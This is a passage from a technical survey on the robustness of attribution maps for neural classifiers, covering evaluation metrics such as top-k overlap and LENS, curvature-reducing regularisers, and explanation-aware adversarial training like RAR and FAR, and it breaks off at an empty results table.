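$$\mathrm{Fid} = \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\big(h_{\text{orig}}(x), h_{\text{new}}(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Dev} = \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\big(h_{\text{orig}}(x), h_{\text{new}}(x')\big) .$$

"Fidelity" here measures how much retraining has changed the maps of clean images. It is a distance, so lower is better, although elsewhere high fidelity usually means a good explanation. "Deviation" also includes the effect of the attack.

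A model can have a low fidelity distance even if it produces the same explanation map for every image. The constant map with the lowest distance is the average of the original maps, and its distance equals their variance, averaged over the pixels. This variance may be small in a dataset whose objects mostly sit in the centre, so a fidelity score should be compared with it. A high distance can also be harmless. If retraining leads a model to rely on a dog's outline instead of the grass, its map should change. That change can raise the fidelity distance, which measures how far the new maps are from the old model's, not how faithfully they show what the new model uses.

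A model can also produce stable maps by no longer distinguishing its inputs. A classifier that assigns the same probabilities to every image has a gradient of zero everywhere, so no perturbation can change its gradient map. Smaller losses of accuracy are easy to miss because of how evaluators choose test images. *Robust Attribution Regularization* scores only images that the model classifies correctly. This excludes explanations of mistakes, but it also means that a less accurate model is scored on fewer and probably easier images.

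Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, made the comparison fairer by using 1,735 ImageNet images that all four of their models, two ordinary and two adversarially trained, classified correctly. They added random noise to each image and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average Spearman correlation between the maps was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained models as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary models' average must have been below 0.03. However, adversarial training had reduced the accuracy of one architecture, ResNet-50, from 75.6 to 56.3 per cent. Testing only on images that every model classifies correctly doesn't show this drop, so robustness scores should be reported with clean accuracy.

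### Does top-k overlap exaggerate the damage?

Suppose a map's highest scores form a vertical line one pixel wide, and a perturbation moves the line one pixel to the right. The map looks the same to a viewer, but its top-k overlap with the original map drops from 1 to 0. Kamath and colleagues argue that penalising such harmless shifts makes attributions seem more fragile than they are and random noise look like a strong attack.

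Their alternative, LENS, also accepts near misses. Let $N_w(S_k)$ contain every pixel in the squares of side $2w+1$ centred on the original top pixels. The version they call recall is

$$\frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap S'_k|}{k},$$

the share of the new top pixels that lie in one of these squares. The precision version swaps the two maps. For one attacked flower photograph, the top-1,000 overlap was 0.14, while LENS with $w = 2$ gave a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.62. They define rank correlations in the same spirit by averaging each map over small squares first. This averaging never increases the L2 distance between two maps, so the Hessian's limit on that distance still holds.

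They also showed people the map of a flower image beside the map of a perturbed copy, without saying which was which. They report that 70 per cent of responses agreed with LENS and 30 per cent with top-k overlap. But they counted a response as agreeing with LENS if the person found the maps different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the perturbed map. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-k overlap. The survey therefore shows that perturbed maps often still look reasonable, but not that people see no change.

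More seriously, LENS can be high by chance. Kamath and colleagues used ImageNet pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, $k = 1{,}000$ and $w = 3$, so each top pixel has a square of 49 pixels around it. If the top pixels were scattered at random, their squares would cover about 61 per cent of the image, and an unrelated map would score about 0.61. The same settings would give about 0.95 for the 128 by 128 pixel flower images. Real maps are usually more concentrated, which lowers the chance level. Kamath and colleagues also propose spacing out the top pixels before comparing maps, but this raises the chance level again.

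The table gives their ImageNet results after random noise for two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. DeepLIFT is a propagation method related to LRP. The last row is the calculated chance level for scattered pixels.

| Method | Top-1,000 overlap: ordinary | Top-1,000 overlap: adversarial | LENS recall: ordinary | LENS recall: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
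| Simple Gradients | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated scattered maps | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

For Integrated Gradients, which model looks more robust depends on the measure. Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on small datasets but not on large ones. The table supports this for the two gradient methods but not for DeepLIFT or LRP, and it covers only random noise. It also seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues, who found that gradient maps of adversarially trained ImageNet models were far more stable under noise. Bansal and colleagues used different models, a different kind of noise and measures that cover the whole map, whereas a measure based on the top 1,000 pixels covers only 2 per cent of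 an image. The overall ranking of pixels could stay stable even if the top few per cent change.

It is also unclear how robust maps are in the worst case when measured by LENS. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the attack to lower LENS directly, it became weaker, even as measured by LENS. They infer that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. For now, high LENS scores come from attacks that are designed to lower something else or that do a poor job of lowering LENS.

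Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, take nearly the opposite position, though they are not replying directly. They object to L2 and similar distances because these don't match human perception, and they measure and train for the stability of the top-k features instead. The two positions are compatible if it matters most which features rank highest, but not exactly which pixels they fall on. Features in a table of loan data have no neighbours, so a shift from income to age is a real change, and exact top-k overlap is the better choice. For photographs, a tolerance of a pixel or two is reasonable, provided the evaluator also reports the chance level.

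### When an explanation has to change

All these measures treat a change in the map as a fault. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual notion of attribution robustness largely ignores differences in the model's output. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the predicted class is still "dog", but an accurate explanation may well have to change.

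Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for one purpose such changes are sometimes unavoidable. Someone whom a bank has refused a loan may want to know what to change in order to get one. This is called recourse. Suppose the person can move their features $x$ by a distance of at most $\delta$, and some reachable point $y$ would improve the decision enough. An attribution is "recourse sensitive" if, wherever such a point exists, the map points towards one:

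$$h(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 .$$

The attribution map may point towards any suitable $y$ and have any nonzero length. Robustness here means only that the map changes continuously with the input. Even with these lenient definitions, Fokkema and colleagues show that there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

A model with one feature shows why a continuous attribution can't always tell a person which way to move. Let $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose the person can move by at most 1 and needs to raise $f$ by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 adds $2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. Moving left by 1 adds $1 - 2x$, which is enough if $x \le 0.25$. To point in a direction that works, the attribution must be negative for every $x$ below −0.25 and positive for every $x$ above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must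 be zero somewhere in between, where either move would work but the attribution indicates neither. SmoothGrad, for instance, returns $2x$ for this model, so it gives no direction at $x = 0$.

Fokkema and colleagues also built a more practical example, an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps. Changing the picture as the maps indicated would have had no effect, but darkening the background would have got it accepted.

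Lower curvature doesn't remove the conflict. Multiplying both $f$ and the required increase by 0.01 reduces the second derivative from 2 to 0.02 but leaves the person's options at every $x$ unchanged. Rescaling the attribution to length one makes the conflict worse, because $2x$ changes gradually around zero while the rescaled attribution jumps from −1 to 1.

The theorem shows only that at least one problematic model exists. In a classification task without restrictions on what the person may change, both properties are possible if the inputs that get the desired decision form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The attribution can then point to the nearest accepted input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few deep networks are likely to. The theorem also assumes a single map per input. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set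 of directions instead, so that the person at $x = 0$ would see both directions. The theorem applies to explanations meant to guide action. A doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis isn't asking how to change the scan, so the theorem gives no reason to accept a fragile map there.

### Stability and faithfulness

A more stable attribution map may describe the model less accurately. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

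A single ReLU shows how it arises, since its gradient is 0 at $x = -0.1$ and 1 at $x = 0.1$. In the table, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise.

| | Score at −0.1 | Score at 0.1 | Change | Error at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

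More noise makes the explanation steadier, but at −0.1 the explanation assigns importance to a feature that the output doesn't respond to. SmoothGrad in effect gives the exact gradient of a smoothed copy of the model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah et al., 2025) describes such copies as surrogates and finds that they produce simpler but less faithful maps.

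This result depends on what counts as faithful. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), Tan and Tian's measure amounts to how well the explanation matches the model's gradient under Gaussian perturbations. Someone interested in the model's behaviour over a wider region might prefer the smoothed score. There is no agreed alternative, and Sarpong and Commey note that tests on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

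Regularisation avoids this error because it smooths the model itself, so the plain gradient describes the smoothed model exactly. But a model whose output hardly changes can still have a gradient that changes a lot. For example, the output of $f(x) = 0.001\sin(1000x)$ never varies by more than 0.002, but its gradient swings between −1 and 1. Tan and Tian argue that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model comes with robust explanations "for free". This can't be true of gradients if "robust" only means that the model's output hardly changes. Making a model robust can also reduce its accuracy, as it did for ResNet-50.

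*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. The constant map shows that robustness isn't sufficient for faithfulness, but a theorem by Yeh and colleagues gives the argument some support. It uses infidelity, their measure of how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to perturbations. If an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst infidelity in a small neighbourhood of the input can't fall below a limit set by the difference between the two sensitivities. Some stabilising can therefore make an explanation more faithful, as long as the explanation changes more than the model's behaviour does.

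## Penalising curvature during training

Large weights and a sharply bending activation function contribute to the input Hessian, as do steep logits when the Hessian is that of the loss. Training can reduce these causes or penalise an estimate of the Hessian directly. Reducing the causes takes less computation but controls the explanation more loosely.

### Weight decay and softplus

Weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. The derivative of this term is $\lambda\theta$, so with learning rate $\alpha$ each update becomes

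$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \alpha\,\big(\nabla_\theta L + \lambda\theta\big).$$

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, though the loss gradient can offset the shrinkage. It needs no extra pass through the network, and most training recipes already include some because it helps models generalise. Smaller weights tighten the earlier bounds for both smooth and ReLU networks.

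Replacing the ReLU with the softplus adds no term to the loss. A smaller $\beta$ lowers the upper bound on the norm of the Hessian, provided the weights don't grow enough to offset the change.

Dombrowski and colleagues tried both in 2020 on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and computed the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range. With pixel values from 0 to 1, such noise has a typical Euclidean length of about 1.4, close to the maximum of 1.7 for an attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255. However, the noise direction was random, and they did not search for directions that would change the gradient maps more.

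Without weight decay, the ReLU network had an accuracy of 85.8 per cent and a correlation of 0.32. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, accuracy rose to 88.6 per cent and the correlation to 0.45. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the correlation reached 0.62 but accuracy fell to 86.1 per cent, still slightly higher than without weight decay. Doubling $\lambda$ to 0.01 added only 0.02 to the correlation and lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points.

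The softplus results followed a similar pattern. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0005, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 1 raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.63 and reduced accuracy from 88.8 to 86.8 per cent.

### Penalising the slope of the loss

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived a method from 1992 called double backpropagation. Writing $\ell(x)$ for the loss on input $x$, training minimises

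$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|^2 .$$

Penalising the squared length of the input gradient takes two backward passes, one to compute the gradient and one to differentiate its squared length with respect to the weights. The penalty limits the slope of the loss but contains no curvature term. If two gradients each have length at most $G$, they differ by at most $2G$, but this bound doesn't apply to maps that are rescaled to a fixed length.

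The penalty reduces curvature in practice. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) found that it cut the average norm of the loss Hessian to about an eighth in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They suggest this happens because one part of the loss Hessian is built from the logits' gradients. Each gradient enters that part twice, so halving all the gradients while the probabilities stay fixed would reduce it to a quarter.

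A model can also reduce the penalty by becoming very confident on its training images while its logits stay steep. With two classes, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so high confidence can make it tiny. Consistent with this, Srinivas and colleagues report that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, even with the gradient penalty, while the ratio of the two norms hardly differed. Confidence shrinks both norms, so its effect would largely cancel in the ratio, though they leave the cause open.

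Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small networks on MNIST, house numbers and a set of printed letters, but did not measure attribution robustness. Their attacks targeted predictions, and they judged the gradient maps only by eye, finding them smoother and easier to interpret. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at digits that an attack had altered until the model misread them. They found 42 per cent of the regularised model's mistakes reasonable, against 26 per cent for an ordinary model (p = 0.07), and "reasonable" included images they couldn't recognise as any digit.

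### Estimating the Hessian without computing it

Dombrowski and colleagues penalised the Hessian of the explained class score directly:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \zeta \sum_{x} \|H(x)\|_F^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over the training images. The penalty pushes down both the typical and the worst-case change in the gradient near each training image. For a CIFAR-10 image, however, the Hessian has 9.4 million entries, and computing it takes a backward pass for each of the 3,072 input values. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), which compared several of these penalties, used the exact Hessian norm only on three tabular datasets.

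Training can avoid the full matrix because multiplying it by a single vector is cheap. For a fixed vector $v$,

$$Hv = \nabla_x\big(v \cdot \nabla_x g(x)\big).$$

The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates the resulting number. According to *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020), this takes one forward and two backward passes, regardless of input size.

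A random $v$ then gives an estimate of the whole Frobenius norm. Let the entries of $v$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that $\mathbb{E}[v_j v_k]$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Writing out the squared length of $Hv$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_{j,k} H_{ij}H_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[v_j v_k] = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^2 = \|H\|_F^2 .$$

On average over the random vectors, the cross terms vanish and only the squared entries of the Hessian remain. In the experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, the estimate from a single random vector per image had a relative error of only about 6 per cent. The error depends on the network, and if the Hessian had just one non-zero eigenvalue, the standard deviation of a one-vector estimate of the squared norm would be 1.4 times its mean. Because the estimate is right on average, the errors tend to cancel over many training steps.

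Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the gradient by roughly $\sigma Hv$, and by the same identity the expected squared norm of that change is $\sigma^2\|H\|_F^2$. Before any rescaling of the map, the penalty therefore minimises almost exactly what a test with Gaussian noise measures, so the test favours this penalty.

Finite differences avoid one of the derivatives. For a small step $h$,

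$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hv) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h} .$$

This needs only two ordinary gradients. If $v$ is the unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the length of the result approximates that eigenvalue. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) estimates the eigenvalue this way. The approximation seems accurate enough for training. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), which penalised gradients with respect to the weights instead of the inputs, reported 94.20 per cent accuracy with finite differences and 94.34 per cent with automatic differentiation.

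A finite step is an advantage for ReLU networks because it can detect gradient changes that the exact Hessian misses. In the two-neuron network from earlier, the exact Hessian is zero at both $a$ and $b$. But a step from $a$ to $b$ crosses both kinks, which produces a gradient change of length 2.83 over a distance of 0.283, so the finite difference is 10.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this in a penalty called CURE. Instead of random vectors, they took one direction $z$ per image, the signs of the loss gradient scaled to length one, and penalised $\|\nabla\ell(x + hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\|^2$. They chose this direction because gradients tend to point where curvature is high. The average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 0.02 for two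 random directions.

CURE was a defence for predictions, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not test whether it also made explanations more robust. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with CURE for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) raised its accuracy under attack from 0 to 36.3 per cent but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.9 to 81.2 per cent.

### What the Hessian penalty added

In the CIFAR-10 noise test, the Hessian penalty stabilised gradient maps more than weight decay or softplus did, at similar accuracy. All four networks in the table use softplus with $\beta = 10$, and the table's correlations are for the strongest noise level.

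| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hessian norm | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 85.6 | 504 | 0.34 |
| Strong weight decay ($\lambda = 0.005$) | 86.1 | 9.5 | 0.64 |
| Hessian penalty ($\zeta = 10^{-5}$) | 85.6 | 8.5 | 0.84 |
| Hessian penalty and moderate decay ($\lambda = 0.0005$) | 87.6 | 7.3 | 0.83 |

The second and third networks have nearly the same Hessian norm, but the third network's maps are much steadier. A likely reason is that strong weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, which doesn't improve the correlation. The average weight norm was 4.8 in the second network and 20.6 in the third.

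The penalty was most useful at moderate strength. With moderate weight decay, raising $\zeta$ from 0 to $10^{-5}$ increased the correlation from 0.49 to 0.83 and reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. Raising it to $10^{-3}$ increased the correlation to 0.90 and reduced accuracy by another 2.8 points. Further increases changed only accuracy.

Dombrowski and colleagues also tested other explanation methods on a network with all three measures and $\zeta = 10^{-6}$. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP, which had little room to improve. The gains shrank when the noise turned a few pixels black or white, especially for softplus and the Hessian penalty. This is plausible because the Hessian at the original image describes only the effect of small changes, and turning a pixel black or white is a large change.

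### Smooth Surface Regularization

Wang and colleagues penalised only the largest eigenvalue, since the worst small step follows its eigenvector. Their Smooth Surface Regularization, or SSR, minimises

$$L + \lambda s \max_i \xi_i ,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian and $s$ is a scaling factor. For ReLU networks they used the closed formula from earlier, $W(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W^\top$. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the much smaller matrix $(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W^\top W$. With ten classes, that matrix is 10 by 10 instead of 3,072 by 3,072. The computation still requires a gradient for every class, which is manageable for CIFAR-10 but heavy for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

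As before, the formula gives zero for a completely confident model and does not capture the kinks. Wang and colleagues set $s$ to a million to bring the penalty to the scale of the loss, which suggests that the eigenvalues were tiny.

Their evaluation was nevertheless the most demanding in this section, because they attacked the explanations. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and perturbed 500 images with two attacks that leave the prediction unchanged. One pushes the top 20 pixels out of the top ranks, and the other steers the map towards a target. The largest permitted change per pixel ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps out of 255. SSR produced more robust maps than ordinary training on nearly every measure, for input gradients, Integrated Gradients and two methods that average gradients over noisy copies. Wang and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy.

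SSR also matched and sometimes beat ordinary adversarial training. But the adversarial training used perturbations with a total length of at most 0.25, while changing every pixel value by 8 steps gives a length of about 1.7 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial training results depended on the settings used, so the comparison doesn't establish that SSR is better. A third competing method, which penalises changes in Integrated Gradients, gave the most robust maps but took longer to train and lost more accuracy.

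### Building low curvature into the layers

The penalties on gradients and Hessians act only at the training images. Srinivas and colleagues instead tried to limit curvature everywhere by changing the layers. They also changed the measure, dividing the Hessian's norm by the gradient's:

$$C(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + \varepsilon} .$$

Here $f$ is the loss, the norm of the Hessian is its largest absolute eigenvalue, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Multiplying $f$ by a constant leaves this normalised curvature practically unchanged. If the normalised curvature is at most $C$ everywhere, a step of length $r$ changes the gradient by at most $rC\,e^{rC}$ times its original length.

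A chain of one-dimensional layers $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$ shows how to control it. Differentiating twice and dividing by $f'$ gives

$$\left|\frac{f''}{f'}\right| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left|\frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\right| \prod_{j<i} |f_j'| .$$

Each layer contributes its own normalised curvature, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. The low-curvature networks limit both factors with three components:

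- A centred softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1 + e^{\beta s}}{2}$. The ordinary softplus grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, but this version turns into the straight line $s/2$. Each layer learns its own $\beta$.
- Spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch a vector, so that no linear layer has a slope above 1.
- A cap $\gamma$, also learned, on the slope of each batch-normalisation layer (a layer that rescales activations to a standard range).

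The loss then includes the term $\lambda_\beta \sum_i \beta_i + \lambda_\gamma \sum_j \log \gamma_j$. This term contains no input gradient and no data, so training needs no second derivatives.

The table gives averages over CIFAR-100 test images for a ResNet-18.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4 |
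| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2 |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0 |

The new layers only matched the simple combination of softplus and weight decay in normalised curvature and accuracy. When Srinivas and colleagues tested the components separately, the centred softplus brought the curvature down to 57, but spectral normalisation left it at 359, higher than in the standard network. Adding the gradient penalty cut the curvature to about a tenth of the standard value and hardly affected accuracy. The gradient penalty alone gave a lower Hessian norm than the low-curvature network but a higher normalised curvature.

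Srinivas and colleagues tested the explanations by measuring the relative change in the gradient under random noise. This change was about ten times smaller in the low-curvature models than in the standard one. However, the noise had a length of at most 0.1, far below the 1.7 of a typical attack. Even with a normalised curvature of 25, a step of length 0.01 could change the gradient by about a quarter of its length, and for a step of length 1.7, the curvature bound gives no useful guarantee.

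Stable gradients and robust predictions were also largely separate. When an attack moved images by a distance of 0.1, the low-curvature network classified 39.7 per cent correctly, barely more than the standard network's 37.6 per cent. The network trained with the gradient penalty alone classified 61.1 per cent correctly.

### Explanations that survive retraining

The same measures help when the model changes and the input stays the same. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that low income was the main reason for refusing a loan, then retrains its model on newer data. If the main reason is now credit history, the applicant may have raised their income for nothing. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) studies how to keep explanations stable after such retraining.

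Their argument has two steps. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights before and after fine-tuning on the new data, $d$ the distance between the two datasets, $K$ the first model's sensitivity to its inputs, and $\gamma$ the strength of weight decay. If the loss is locally quadratic and has a unique minimum, then

$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{K d}{\gamma}} + \text{a small constant} .$$

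Weight decay increases the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights around its minimum, so new data can't move the minimum as far. The second step limits how much the gradient map changes for a given change in the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, that limit grows with the size of the weights and with the activation function's maximum curvature.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets, using networks with five layers of 50 neurons. For life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization, they trained one model on the years before 2012 and another from scratch on all years. The average distance between the two models' gradients was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with $\gamma = 0.001$ and 0.003 with $\gamma = 0.01$. With $\gamma = 0.001$, replacing the ReLU with a softplus of $\beta = 5$ reduced the distance further, to 0.076.

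Some of the hundredfold drop from weight decay may only reflect smaller gradients. But on a dataset of loan applications, weight decay and softplus also made the two models agree on more of their top five features, counting only features with the same sign in both. This measure doesn't depend on the size of the gradients. Meyer and colleagues found the same trend for SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, which suggests the benefit extends beyond plain gradients, at least on tabular data.

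They recommend the smallest $\beta$ and the strongest weight decay that leave accuracy intact, and fine-tuning the old model instead of training a new one from scratch. Higher learning rates made explanations less stable under retraining, so the large learning rates that Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) compared with curvature penalties could be a drawback for models that need regular updates, even if they protect against altered inputs.

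## Training against the worst-case change in the explanation

A curvature penalty measures the Hessian at the training image, often in random directions, and may miss the one direction that an attacker would find. Explanation-aware adversarial training searches for that direction while the model learns. In its simplest form it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(h(x'),\, h(x)\big)\Big],$$

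where $\ell(x)$ is the classification loss, $h$ the attribution map and $D$ a distance between maps. The inner search looks for the nearby input $x'$ whose map differs most from the map of $x$. The outer step then updates the weights to bring the two maps closer while still predicting the right label.

As in ordinary adversarial training, the search only approximates the worst-case change. It is harder here because, with a gradient-based map, both the search steps and the weight updates need second derivatives.

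### One training step of Robust Attribution Regularization

*Robust Attribution Regularization*, or RAR, builds its penalty from Integrated Gradients. The usual version explains a class score and starts from a fixed baseline such as a black image. RAR explains the loss and takes the training image itself as the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell\big(x + \alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

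These scores divide the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels. The objective called IG-NORM penalises the sum of their absolute values:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x'} \|\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\|_1 .$$

On MNIST, one training step went as follows:

1. For each of 50 images, the search started from a random point at most 0.3 away in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It approximated the integral by averaging the gradients at 10 points between $x$ and $x'$, then moved the pixels in steps of 0.01 to increase the penalty. After each move it projected $x'$ back into the permitted range. It did this 40 times.
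3. With $x'$ fixed, the program recomputed the integral from 50 points, added the penalty to the loss on the original image and updated the weights.

Training repeated this for 100,000 batches.

The second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, moves the classification loss inside the search:

$$\max_{x'} \big\{\ell(x') + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1\big\} .$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary adversarial training. The same result follows from penalising the plain sum of the scores instead of their absolute values. By completeness the scores add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, so with a weight of 1,

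$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'} \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = \ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big(\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big) = \max_{x'} \ell(x') .$$

Ordinary adversarial training therefore controls only the sum of the attributions. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, that sum is 0, while the sum of absolute values, which IG-NORM penalises, is 6. In a one-layer classifier with a suitable loss, the worst perturbation moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so no attributions cancel and the two sums are equal. IG-NORM with $\lambda = 1$ is then exactly ordinary adversarial training.

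However, the RAR penalty does not exactly measure the change in the map that a user would see. Suppose the loss is $x_1x_2$ and the input moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. With a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients map changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The RAR scores are $(0, 1)$, because only the second feature moved, so they match the change in the map only in total.

For small perturbations, the IG-NORM penalty is close to $\epsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$, which depends on the slope of the loss but not on its curvature. IG-NORM therefore penalises even a linear model, whose gradient is the same at every input. *Robust Attribution Regularization* similarly shows that a one-point approximation of the integral turns the objective into a gradient penalty like that of Ross and Doshi-Velez.

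### What RAR achieved in 2019

The original tests used an attack that alters Integrated Gradients maps while keeping the prediction the same. The table gives the top-k overlap after the attack, with $k = 1{,}000$ for the flower photographs and 100 for the other datasets.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
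| IG-NORM | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement on flowers and traffic signs came from ordinary adversarial training, and the explanation term added a smaller gain. By Kendall's correlation, IG-NORM was slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and flowers, while IG-SUM-NORM was better on all four datasets. IG-SUM-NORM's clean accuracy was at most two percentage points below that of ordinary adversarial training. On flowers, the difference was two of the 136 test images.

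The advantage also depended on the number of points in the weight update, which the researchers varied from 10 to 100 on MNIST. The overlap for IG-NORM ranged from 0.60 to 0.71 without a clear trend, although more points should approximate the integral better. They chose 50, which gave the best result. With 100 points, IG-NORM did worse than ordinary adversarial training on both overlap and Kendall's correlation.

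*Robust Attribution Regularization* reports that the optimisation worked poorly. When training on MNIST stopped, the classification loss was about 1, but the attribution penalty was still between 10 and 20. Training became very unstable as networks grew deeper, and the researchers suspected that the second derivatives were the cause. Their largest model was a residual network with only five blocks.

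IG-SUM-NORM still beat ordinary adversarial training on three datasets when tested with input gradients instead of Integrated Gradients. On Fashion-MNIST it did worse than adversarial training, with an overlap of 0.55 against 0.58, although it had a large lead there with Integrated Gradients.

### Comparing the maps directly

*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general framework for robust attributions. Its first objective is the nested problem above, with any differentiable attribution method and any choice of distance. An external target map, such as a human annotation, can also replace $h(x)$. The second objective includes the classification loss in the search for the worst-case perturbation, as IG-SUM-NORM does. RAR is a special case of the framework. When $x$ is its own baseline, its map is zero, so the distance between the maps of $x$ and $x'$ is $\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1$.

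Ivankay and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with a black baseline in their experiments, so their penalty compares the maps a user would see. They measured distance as $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the maps. They would have preferred rank correlation or top-k overlap, but neither is differentiable. The first objective gives AAT, whose search stops if the predicted class changes. The second gives AdvAAT, whose search may change the prediction as well as the map. Both searches replace the ReLU's second derivative with that of a softplus, which doesn't alter how the map itself is computed.

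The table shows results on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. The attack targeted the maps and left the prediction unchanged.

| Training | Top-300 overlap | Kendall's correlation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
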